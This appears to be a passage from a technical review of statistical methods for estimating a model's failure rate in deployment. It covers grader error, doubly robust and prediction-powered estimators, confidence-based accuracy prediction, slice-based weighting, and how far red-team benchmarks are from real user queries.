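If the grader has the same error rates on two models, the gap between their flagged shares is (s − a) times the true gap, so it is too small but has the right sign. But the grader may miss a larger share of one model's failures. Suppose it raises no false alarms and catches 90% of the failures of a model that fails 5% of the time, but only 60% of the failures of a model that fails 6% of the time. It then flags 4.5% of the first model's outputs and 3.6% of the second's, which makes the worse model look better.

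Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3), and a different grader produced the same reversal. Correcting both models' Mistral Large results with one shared pair of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. The value of s − a was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than chance, and 0.38 on Qwen's.

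Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model, but this removes much of the saving in human labour that makes the shared correction attractive. In biology, separate measurements would have clearly shown that the shared correction was unreliable. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the error rates looked similar enough to share, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points with high confidence.

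Grader error also limits what we can learn from OpenAI's deployment simulation. The forecasts and the later rates came from the same graders, so a close match is good evidence that the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. Both figures could still be well above or below the true failure rate.

### Adding weighted residuals

An imputed average depends on good predictions of failure, and a weighted estimate depends on good weights. The *doubly robust* estimator combines them and is correct in large samples if either part is. It starts from the imputed average and adds a correction from the labelled evaluation results:

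doubly robust estimate = (1/N) Σ m̂(x_j) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(x_i) [L_i − m̂(x_i)]

The first sum runs over the N deployment inputs and the second over the n evaluation results. The quantity in square brackets is a *residual*, the observed loss minus the loss the imputation model predicted. If the predictions are right, the residuals average zero for every kind of input, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted residuals measure the error in the imputed average on the deployment mix, and adding them removes it.

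In the running example, suppose the imputation model predicts a failure rate of 10% for conversations with distressed users instead of 20%. This amounts to 5 failures among the 50 labelled conversations, but there are 10. The 5 extra failures each have a weight of 2, so they add 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point, to the imputed average of 3.9%.

| Mistake, for distressed users | Imputed average | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
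|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Predicted failure rate of 10%, not 20% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Weight of 1.5, not 2 | 4.9% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.65% |

With fixed predictions and weights, the bias is the average product of their errors:

bias = E_P[(ŵ − w)(m − m̂)]

In the last row this is 5% × (−0.5) × 0.10, or −0.25 percentage points. The product of two small errors is much smaller than either one. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 for the weights and 0.05 for the predictions, the bias is at most half a percentage point, compared with up to 10 points for weighting alone.

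The product isn't always small. If the developer put the weight at 6 and also predicted a failure rate of 10%, the doubly robust estimate would be 6.9%, further from the truth than the imputed average alone. Double robustness guarantees a correct estimate only when the weights or the predictions are correct, so it is of little use to a developer who has reason to distrust both.

The developer also has to compute the residuals on results that the imputation model wasn't trained on. A flexible model can fit its training results almost perfectly, which leaves residuals near zero and removes the correction. The usual solution is to rotate through parts of the labelled results, as in cross-validation.

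Ulichney and Coston extend the estimator to hospitals where doctors order a confirming test for only some patients. If doctors test half the patients of a certain kind, each one tested counts double, on top of the ordinary importance weight. On intensive-care records, the extended estimator tracked the true deployment error more closely than methods that corrected for only the missing tests or only the change of population. The same adjustment would suit a developer whose staff grade some kinds of response more often than others, as long as the recorded features explain which ones they grade.

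### A random audit of deployment

A developer who can pay people to judge a random sample of m deployment responses can estimate deployment error without weights or the covariate-shift assumption. This *audit* gives an unbiased estimate, but in the running example its standard error is still about 0.68 percentage points with 1,000 verdicts.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a model grader to get more out of the same audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data such as measurements of galaxies and proteins, where a machine-learning system can predict far more outcomes than researchers can measure. The grader judges a large number N of deployment responses, and the audit shows how far its verdicts are off on average:

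estimate = (share of the N responses flagged) − (1/m) Σ (grader's verdict − human verdict)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. It judges 100,000 responses and flags 6.3% of them. In an audit of 1,000 further responses, people find 49 failures and the grader flags 63 responses, so it flags 1.4 percentage points too many. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 6.3% − 1.4%, or 4.9%, with a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. Getting the same precision from human verdicts alone would take about 1,900 verdicts.

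The gain comes from the grader's verdicts agreeing with the human ones on most responses, so that the difference between them varies less than the human verdicts themselves. If the grader is poor, this stops being true. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions merely fail to improve efficiency. That is too generous to the basic version, which can be less precise than ignoring the grader. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this in large samples by adjusting how much the grader counts:

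estimate = audit failure rate + λ (share flagged among the N responses − share flagged in the audit)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic version, and λ = 0 gives the plain audit. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts agree. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the audit of 1,000, with a true failure rate of 4.9%.

| Method | Grader with 2% false alarms | Grader with 10% false alarms |
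|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Correction for grader error rates | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| PPI++ | 0.43 | 0.59 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bottom three rows come in this order for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, given large samples and a random audit. The Rogan–Gladen correction comes last because it uses the audit only to estimate the grader's error rates and leaves out the audit's failure rate, which is direct evidence about the quantity the developer wants.

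Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, treating a random tenth of the votes as the audit. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with basic prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate correction, the widest of which covers nearly every possible win rate. In several cases, the interval based on raw grader verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

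The PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks, however. Each audit had only about 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Prediction-powered inference more or less kept the graders from making the estimates worse, but they agreed with people so weakly that they seem to have added nothing useful.

The grader must also be independent of the audit. If the developer rewrites the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the 1,000 human ones, the audit will understate the grader's errors on cases outside the audit. Keeping a separate set of human verdicts for tuning avoids this.

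An audit can deliberately sample some kinds of response more often than others, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers such designs. In the running example, a developer with 1,000 human verdicts would do best to use about 270 on short questions, 515 on agentic tasks and 215 on distressed users, then weight the results so that each kind counts in proportion to its share of use. This lowers the standard error of the human count from 0.68 to 0.58 points, before any grader is used. The developer sets the sampling rates, so it knows the weights exactly.

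### When the labelled sample is shifted

If we skip the audit and correct the grader with the human verdicts from the old evaluation set, prediction-powered inference relies on the grader's average error being the same in the evaluation as in use. Lee and colleagues point out that this condition can fail even if the grader behaves identically in both, because its average error depends on how many failures there are to miss.

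Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures (s = 0.9) and has 2% false alarms (a = 0.02). On the evaluation set, where the failure rate is 2.7%, it flags 1.7 points too many. Subtracting that excess from the 6.3% flagged in deployment gives an estimate of 4.6%, while the true rate is 4.9%. If s and a are the same in evaluation and deployment, the estimate misses a fraction 1 − (s − a) of the gap between the two failure rates. That fraction is 12% for this grader and would be 80% for one with s − a of 0.2.

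The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 4.9%, because it only needs s and a to be the same in both settings. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its lower precision. But s and a are averages over kinds of response, so a change in the mix can alter them. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable agentic responses and 1% of the others. Because agentic tasks are more common in deployment, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1.6% in the evaluation to 2.6% in deployment. The Rogan–Gladen correction now gives 6.0%, while prediction-powered inference gives 5.6%. Which method does better depends on how the grader's mistakes vary, and a developer can't check that without labels from deployment.

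An audit of real deployment responses can also become shifted if raters skip some of them. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the researchers excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks. Raters may also decline to judge upsetting material. If they skipped half of the conversations with distressed users in the running example, the audit would give a failure rate of 4.1%.

The remedy is to weight the human verdicts in the correction term, which turns prediction-powered inference into the doubly robust estimator with the grader as its imputation model. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on simulated data and on PRISM and DICES, two collections of rated chatbot conversations. They made the labelled sample differ from the deployment sample in both conversations and raters, and dropped some ratings to simulate raters quitting.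 For PRISM, they used ratings from GPT-5 in place of human ratings.

The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval for the average rating contained the true value, averaged over the conditions they tried.

| Method | Simulated data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Imputed average | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, separate models for shift and missing ratings | 85% | 82% | 32% |
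| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ failed almost completely, although it is the best of the simple methods when the audit is random. Its intervals were narrow and in the wrong place. The best doubly robust version did far better, with intervals only about 1.7 points wide on PRISM's 100-point scale. Most of its advantage over the other doubly robust version comes from estimating each weight in one step, with essentially the same criterion as least-squares importance fitting, instead of dividing one uncertain estimate by another.

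These results are strong evidence against using PPI++ on a shifted sample, but weaker evidence that the doubly robust method will work elsewhere. Guerdan and colleagues controlled the shift, and for the main experiments they simulated the grader's ratings by adding errors of a chosen size to the human ratings. The theory also assumes good enough weights. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which combines several sets of machine predictions, likewise requires accurate density ratios with a finite mean square.

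For language models, that requirement can be very hard to meet when the human verdicts are about an older model's responses. The weight of a response is the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. If the new model is 5% less likely to choose each token (a word or piece of a word), a 200-token response gets a weight of about 0.00004. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports a simulation with a large shift in which nearly all the weights were close to zero. The correction term was close to zero too, so the doubly robust estimate kept most of the grader's bias.

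Xiang and colleagues instead base the weights on similarity in meaning. They convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and choose weights that bring the labelled responses as close as possible to the new model's responses. In the basic version, each new response's share of the weight goes to the most similar labelled response. Their estimates had the lowest average error in the simulation as the shift grew.

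The method doesn't require knowing how likely either model was to write a given response, so it also works for models that outsiders can reach only through an API. But the developer has to assume that the grader makes similar mistakes on similar responses. That seems reasonable when the grader is judging the tone of a conversation, but it is harder to believe for code, where two patches can differ by one character and only one of them contains a bug that the grader misses.

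## Which method errs less

Weill and Wang compared weighting with pseudo-labels on one dataset, the 900 raisins mentioned earlier. They used a penalised logistic regression to predict which of two varieties each raisin belonged to from seven measurements, and they used each method to choose the penalty.

To create a shift, Weill and Wang sent each raisin to the deployment set with a probability that depended on its first measurement, x, after scaling:

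chance of deployment = min(1, (x − smallest x)² / 3)

The other raisins formed the evaluation set. Since the split depended only on x, the probability of each variety given a raisin's measurements was the same in both sets, so covariate shift held by construction. The best penalty for deployment was about 100 times larger than the best one for evaluation. In Wang's three-penalty simulation, the best penalty was smaller for deployment, so a developer can't rely on a fixed rule for whether to raise or lower the penalty.

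The weighting baselines used weights estimated by kernel mean matching or KLIEP and a penalty chosen by weighted cross-validation. The experiment was run in two versions, with the evaluation data divided into two parts in one and five in the other. The table shows the average log loss on deployment raisins over 100 random seeds.

| Selection method | Two parts | Five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 0.502 | 0.442 |
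| KLIEP weights | 0.478 | 0.434 |
| Kernel mean matching weights | 0.469 | 0.449 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.428 | 0.383 |
| Oracle, using deployment labels | 0.373 | 0.376 |

Pseudo-labelling did better than weighting in both versions. With two parts, pseudo-labels closed 57% of the gap between ordinary validation and the oracle, and the better weighting method closed 26%. With five parts, pseudo-labels closed 89%, while kernel mean matching did slightly worse than ignoring the shift, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The five-part version gave the imputation model four-fifths of the evaluation data instead of half, which may be why pseudo-labels came so close to the oracle.

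The design may have put weighting at a disadvantage, however. If Weill and Wang scaled x by its standard deviation, as people often do, then every raisin more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the smallest went to the deployment set, and no choice of weights can make up for their absence from the evaluation set. A logistic regression can still extrapolate to these raisins, and its pseudo-labels will be good if the pattern it learned holds for them. If x was instead scaled to run from 0 to 1, overlap holds and this objection doesn't apply. All 100 seeds also reused the same 900 raisins, so the narrow confidence intervals are little evidence of how the methods would compare on other datasets.

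### Two comparisons without weighting

Weill and Wang's simulations did not include weighting, although the true weights were known. In the most severe case, with 32,000 labelled points, only about 19 validation points lay in the right half of the range. Each had a weight of 848, so weighted validation would have depended almost entirely on those 19 noisy labels. The imputation model used the same 19 labels, plus the assumption that the curve is smooth. A comparison with weighting would have been useful for measuring how much that assumption helped.

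Their experiment on medical images also had no importance-weighting baseline. They trained a large image model to detect tumours in small patches of tissue slides from the Camelyon17 collection, using about 302,000 patches from three hospitals. They used each method to decide when to stop training and judged the result on patches from another hospital. A separate copy of the model, trained on 33,560 held-out patches from the same three hospitals, supplied the pseudo-labels.

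| Training run | Ordinary validation | Pseudo-labels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Mean log loss | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Pseudo-labels did better every time because ordinary validation let training continue until the model had overfitted to the first three hospitals. But the average log loss of 0.82 is still poor, since a model that always gives a 50% chance of a tumour has a log loss of 0.69. The first run also shows that a selection score can be a poor estimate of error. The pseudo-labels correctly favoured stopping after one pass through the data, but the log loss they gave for that point was 0.35, about half of the true 0.66.

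Weill and Wang explain that kernel mean matching and KLIEP would have needed a table with billions of entries. Using only 2,000 deployment patches solved the memory problem, but the weights then came out nearly equal and corrected nothing. Estimating the weights with a classifier needs no such table, so this argument doesn't rule it out. But because hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, a classifier might have told them apart almost perfectly, and a few patches would then have received enormous weights. The differences in staining and scanning may also break the covariate-shift assumption, so Weill and Wang don't treat this experiment as evidence for their theorem.

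### When weighting should help

Theory gives a clearer account of when weighting improves a fitted model, which depends on whether the model can represent the true relationship. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to n noisy evaluation points whose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the deployment inputs have density 2x, so the importance weight is 2x. The table gives the approximate excess risk in deployment when the true curve is a line and when it is x².

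| True curve | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line | 2.0/n | 2.4/n |
| x² | 0.0056 + 2.0/n | 0.0033 + 2.4/n |

If the truth is a line, weighting makes the error 20% larger at every sample size, because both fits are right on average and weighting only adds variance. If the truth is x², no line fits everywhere, and weighting finds the line that fits best where deployment inputs are common. That reduces the bias from 0.0056 to 0.0033, but the reduction exceeds the extra variance only above about 180 labelled points. With 100 points, the developer would get a smaller error without weighting, even though the model is wrong.

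Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of the result in the top row. When a linear model is correct and the noise is equally large everywhere, the unweighted fit predicts at least as well in deployment as any flattened or fully weighted fit, or any average of them. Weill and Wang cite a broader result, which Ge and colleagues proved in 2024. When a parametric model (one with a fixed number of coefficients) is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood on the evaluation data is efficient for deployment in large samples.

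Kernel methods are flexible enough that the model is less likely to be wrong, but their penalty introduces a bias of its own. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, show that if the weights are bounded, a developer who chooses the right penalty can still get the best error rate, up to a logarithmic factor, without weighting. This is because, with bounded weights, a curve that is accurate enough on the evaluation distribution must also be accurate in deployment. Ma and colleagues had shown this for squared error. Feng and colleagues cover many other losses, including the logistic loss for yes-or-no outcomes and the check loss for predicting a quantile, such as a waiting time that 90% of customers won't exceed.

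That argument fails if the weights have no upper bound, because the curve's errors may lie where the weights are huge. Feng and colleagues show that unweighted fitting is then suboptimal, even if the mean squared weight is finite. Weighting with a suitable cap restores a near-optimal rate, which again matches what Ma and colleagues found for squared error. Wang's guarantee for pseudo-labels still holds, because it depends on the transfer sample size and doesn't require bounded weights. However, Wang leaves open whether pseudo-labels can match the rate of capped weighting. A developer may also struggle to tell whether the weights are unbounded, because any finite sample of them has a largest value.

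These results concern fitting a model. A developer measuring the model's failure rate still needs the correction, even if the model is well specified. In the running example, the raw rate of 2.7% is too low however well the developer trained the AI system. The theory does apply to the imputation model that predicts each input's chance of failure. If its form is right, the developer can fit it without weights and average its predictions over the deployment inputs. If its form is wrong, weighting the fit should reduce the bias, given enough labelled failures.

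### Predicting accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives a confidence with each prediction, and several methods use these confidences to estimate accuracy without deployment labels. The simplest method averages them. A model that is 90% confident on half of its inputs and 70% confident on the other half should be right 80% of the time if it is *calibrated*, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

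Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), doesn't require calibrated confidences. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the evaluation set. The developer finds the threshold that 90% of its confidences on that set exceed, say 0.70, and then measures the share of deployment inputs with confidence above 0.70. If that share is 82%, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The estimate is good only if the share above the threshold still roughly matches the model's accuracy after the shift, which the developer can't check without labels.

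Baek and colleagues proposed another approach in 2022, agreement-on-the-line, which compares the predictions of several models. It requires training extra models, and it won't detect an error if all the models make the same new mistake in deployment.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPE (Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation), a method that combines confidence with importance weights.

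1. Estimate importance weights with a classifier.
2. Use the weighted evaluation results to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence.
3. Apply this corrected confidence to each deployment input and average.

PAPE is therefore an imputed average whose imputation model uses only the confidence score as input and is trained on weighted data. Białek and colleagues prove that when PAPE estimates accuracy, its error can't exceed the average calibration error that remains in deployment.

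They tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and five types of classifier. The classifiers were trained on data from 2015, and the estimation methods used labelled data from 2016 to estimate the classifiers' accuracy on groups of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Exclusions left 959 combinations of dataset and classifier and more than 36,000 groups.

Białek and colleagues measured each error in units of the normal sampling variation for a group of 2,000 predictions. Even an estimate equal to the classifier's exact long-run accuracy would have a mean error of about 0.8 and a root-mean-square error of about 1, because the number of correct predictions in any such group varies by chance. The last column of the table subtracts this unavoidable part from the squared error and gives the approximate share of the rest that each method removed.

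| Method | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Avoidable squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 1.62 | 2.88 | 0% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.79 | 7% |
| Change in average confidence, with a fitted line | 1.13 | 1.80 | 69% |
| Calibrated confidence, unweighted | 1.08 | 1.75 | 72% |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.40 | 87% |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 | 91% |

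Importance weighting did much better here than its reputation for instability might suggest. PAPE had lower error for every type of classifier, but the margin was small. For a classifier that is 80% accurate, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points, so weighting was off by 0.93 points on average and PAPE by 0.87. The difference is statistically significant, but that is easy to achieve with 36,000 groups, many of which contain the same people scored by different classifiers. PAPE's lead was larger when accuracy had changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs the estimate.

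The researchers who ran the test were also comparing their own method with its rivals. Much of the research took place at NannyML, a company that makes model-monitoring software, and its researchers chose the settings for the rival methods. They also adapted thresholded confidence to the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. On F1, it did worse than assuming no change (2.97 against 2.53), but its inventors designed it only for accuracy.

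Białek and colleagues argue that PAPE's estimates should usually vary less than those from weighting, and prove it for the case with no shift. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every input, the labelled results vary between right and wrong, while the predicted chance stays at 0.9. Their calculation treats the corrected confidences as exact, but in practice the developer learns them from the same noisy labels, so they contain some of the same noise. A 2024 version of the paper includes a small experiment using employment data from California. All the methods became less accurate with fewer deployment inputs, and weighting lost the most accuracy.

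No method was consistently best in later studies. In simulations with controlled shifts, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case (*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*). *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a new method that did best in a test with linear models and sparse shifts, in which only a few features change. Its detection power was 0.848, compared with about 0.14 for the others. The test used linear models partly because reweighting helps when a model is too simple for its task, so these conditions may favor the new method.

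Garg and colleagues prove that all these estimators need some assumption about what kind of shift has occurred. For example, a medical test might catch 90% of ill patients and wrongly flag 30% of healthy ones. In the evaluation, half the patients are ill, so 60% test positive and the test is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 84% test positive. Under covariate shift, patients with a given result are as likely to be ill as before, and the test is now right 77% of the time. But if illness has become more common and the test still flags the same shares of ill and healthy patients, it is right 88% of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so no method can give the correct answer in both.

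### A test on language models

None of these experiments measured how often a language model fails. They used raisins, tissue slides, census records or simulated data, and recent work such as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still formulates the problem for image classifiers. Guerdan and colleagues came closer by estimating average ratings of chatbot conversations, but an average rating is easier to estimate than the rate of an uncommon failure.

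PAPE has a further problem with chatbots because it needs a confidence for each output, and the probability that a chatbot assigns to its next word is not the probability that its response is acceptable. A developer could use a grader's score instead, but would have to rely on a labelled set with few failures to learn how that score relates to real failures. Białek and colleagues also say that PAPE works best when the inputs have few features, because it still has to estimate weights. Describing a prompt could take hundreds of features.

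To find out which method errs less, researchers could test each one on ten groups of users with different mixes of prompts, since a method can get one group right by luck. They would run one model on 5,000 random prompts from each group and have people grade every response. Each method would then estimate the group's failure rate using only the ungraded prompts and the grades from an ordinary evaluation set. At a failure rate of 4.9%, the withheld grades would give each group's true rate to within a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal errors of a point or two.

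The most useful score for a method would be the number of human verdicts it saves. At a failure rate of 4.9%, a method that is typically off by one percentage point is about as accurate as grading 460 random responses from deployment. A method that is off by two points is only as accurate as grading fewer than 120, which most developers could do themselves. A method's theoretical guarantees hardly matter if it takes weeks of engineering to match the accuracy of an afternoon of grading.

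The researchers should also build a second evaluation set by sampling prompts from the ten groups, with known sampling rates for each kind of prompt. Covariate shift and overlap would then hold by design, and the researchers would know the exact weights. If a method did well on this set but badly on the ordinary one, the likely cause would be a broken assumption or missing prompts in the ordinary set. If it did badly on both, better data probably wouldn't fix it. Repeating the test with several models would show whether a method that gets the failure rate wrong can still rank the models correctly.

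The census results suggest that the best method would combine importance weights with predictions of failure, as PAPE and the doubly robust estimator do, but this is weak evidence because prompts are so different from census records. People outside AI companies could run a version of the experiment themselves, using WildChat conversations as the deployment prompts and testing an open-weight model.

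## Whether the evaluation covers the inputs that matter

The corrected failure rate in the running example comes from dividing prompts into three kinds, and a different division would give a different rate. Suppose that 120 of the 150 agentic tasks in the evaluation were short, with 3 failures (2.5%), and 30 were long, with 6 failures (20%). If half of the agentic tasks in deployment are long, the model fails on about 11% of agentic tasks there instead of 6%, and the deployment error is 7.0% instead of 4.9%.

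### Fine and coarse descriptions

The table shows what happens to the weighted estimate as the developer describes each prompt in more detail. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Description of each prompt | Estimated failure rate | Standard error | Weight-based sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts in one class | 2.7% | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Three kinds | 4.9% | 1.0 | 633 |
| Three kinds, with agentic tasks split by length | 7.0% | 1.7 | 459 |
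| Full text | None | None | None |

A finer description corrects more of the mismatch, but it spreads the same 1,000 results over more classes. After the split, only 30 long tasks represent a fifth of all deployment prompts, so the standard error rises.

The last row, which uses the full text, is the extreme case because people rarely send the same long prompt word for word. Almost no deployment prompt also appears in the evaluation, so every labelled prompt gets a weight of zero and the deployment prompts would need infinite weights. A classifier can smooth these weights, but with many features they vary too much to be useful.

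The error from a description that is too coarse depends on three numbers. For the agentic tasks, they are the share of the class in use (40%), the change in its make-up (long tasks rise from 20% of the class to 50%), and the gap between the failure rates inside it (17.5 points):

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.175 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A coarse class does not bias the estimate if its make-up stays the same or if the model fails equally often on everything in it. The developer can check these conditions only for features they have thought of, using unlabelled prompts to see whether the make-up has changed and the evaluation results to compare failure rates.

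More detail can also make an estimate worse. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, give an example with two features. One affects how often the model errs and has a different average in deployment. The other has no effect on errors, but it always lies between 0 and 1 in the evaluation and between −1 and 0 in deployment. Weighting on both features gives every labelled result a weight of zero, so the estimated error is zero however bad the model is. Weighting on the relevant feature alone gives the right answer. For prompts, the irrelevant feature could be a date in the instructions, if every evaluation prompt has a date in March and every deployment prompt has one in June. (This assumes that the model ignores the date. If the date tells the model that it is being tested, it is no longer irrelevant.)

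Some researchers have trained neural networks to describe inputs in a way that makes evaluation and deployment look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the descriptions match and the model does well on the labelled data but fails in deployment, because the link between description and outcome has changed. The first row of the table is a crude version of this problem, since describing every input as "a prompt" makes the two settings match perfectly but leaves the estimate at the uncorrected 2.7%.

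### How far test prompts are from real ones

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured how similar the prompts were by the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and by embeddings, which represent meaning.

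| Similarity | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between the benchmarks and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to each other as they are to ordinary queries. This is unsurprising for collections of harmful requests, but it means a failure rate on AdvBench is weak evidence of the rate ordinary users will encounter.

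The 0.057 is hard to interpret because people ask chatbots about so many things that two random queries may have little in common. If so, even a perfectly representative test set would score low. Kaur also measured distances between whole collections, and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur takes this to mean that neither benchmark represents deployment. It also suggests that the two benchmarks wouldn't be good substitutes for each other. A developer can't learn from an average similarity which kinds of deployment prompt are missing, or how often the model fails on them.

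The comparison is even less informative about deliberate attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, while AdvBench and HarmBench are supposed to resemble the requests of people trying to misuse a model. As Kaur points out, a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as its designers intended. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. This seems right, since another thousand prompts from the same narrow region would not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

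A test without failures puts no limit on the deployment error unless the developer assumes something about how the test and deployment inputs are related. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.01% of the test distribution and 99% of use, and the model fails on it every time. A test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, would have a 95% chance of finding no failures. Overlap holds here because the largest weight is finite, but that weight is 9,900, which is far too large for a sample of 520.

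### Weighting on chosen slices

Mandoline, the method that Chen, Goel and colleagues propose, has the developer choose the description. It works as follows.

1. Write a set of *slicing functions*, which are yes-or-no rules such as "the text contains the word *not*" or "the photo is blurry".
2. Apply the rules to the labelled evaluation examples and the unlabelled deployment examples, so that a short list of answers replaces each full input.
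3. Use half of the labelled examples to estimate importance weights from these answers.
4. Use the other half to calculate the weighted error rate.

The estimated weight has the form

ŵ(x) ∝ exp(δ₁g₁(x) + δ₂g₂(x) + … + δ_k g_k(x))

where g_i(x) is 1 if rule i applies to x and −1 if it doesn't, and the method chooses the coefficients δ with a version of KLIEP. Ten rules have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but this formula needs only ten coefficients, plus one for each pair of rules that the developer says are related. The developer can also state how often each rule is wrong, and the method allows for those mistakes.

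The approach accepts some bias in exchange for more stable weights. Chen, Goel and colleagues prove an error bound with a separate term for changes that the slices miss. If the developer in the running example slices agentic tasks without regard to length, this term is 24 percentage points, while the actual bias is 2.1 points. The bound is loose because it must also hold for models whose failures depend far more on length than this one's do. It is mainly useful for showing that more labelled data can't remove this part of the error.

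The researchers compared Mandoline with the unadjusted evaluation result and with weights that a classifier estimated from the full features. The table gives each accuracy estimate's average error in percentage points.

| Task | What changed in deployment | Unadjusted | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling faces as male or female | Blurry photos rose from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
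| Detecting toxic comments | Mix of identity groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Relating two sentences, three possible answers | Wider range of text | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Relating two sentences, two possible answers | Wider range of text | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The first two tasks favoured slices, because the researchers created the shifts themselves and knew which feature had changed. Even so, on toxic comments the classifier came closer without using that information. More encouragingly, simple keyword rules, such as looking for "man" or "male", worked as well as human annotations of the groups each comment mentioned.

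The sentence tasks are a better test. In these, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The labelled examples came from a dataset with one genre of text, and the deployment examples came from a dataset with many. Nobody knew exactly what had changed, so the researchers made slices from each model's answers and its uncertainty about them. Across eight models, this reduced the average error in the accuracy estimates from 6.2 points to 3.6, and the worst error from 15.6 to 5.9. The estimates also ranked the models correctly except for the top three, whose true accuracies were within one point of each other. The averages are uncertain because they cover only eight models, but the smaller worst-case error is useful to a developer who has just one model to assess.

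Slices based on uncertainty also worked fairly well when the researchers applied classifiers of film reviews to other kinds of text. The average error of the estimates was between 0.2 and 4.7 points on four new datasets, including one of Twitter posts where accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. These slices use the same information as PAPE, so they have the same drawback for chatbots.

A further experiment shows how much the choice of slices matters. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another can learn the shortcut of assuming that it does whenever the two share the same words. This is wrong for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", for example. In the labelled data, the shortcut failed on only 1.7% of pairs with such overlap. The deployment data came from HANS, a dataset made to expose the shortcut, where it fails on half of such pairs. The researchers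 moved 1% of HANS into the labelled data so that the evaluation included some of these examples, then added slices one group at a time.

| Slices used | Average error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 16.9 |
| Plus signs that the second sentence doesn't follow | 11.8 |
| Plus sentence structure | 6.9 |
| Plus the model's uncertainty | 5.9 |
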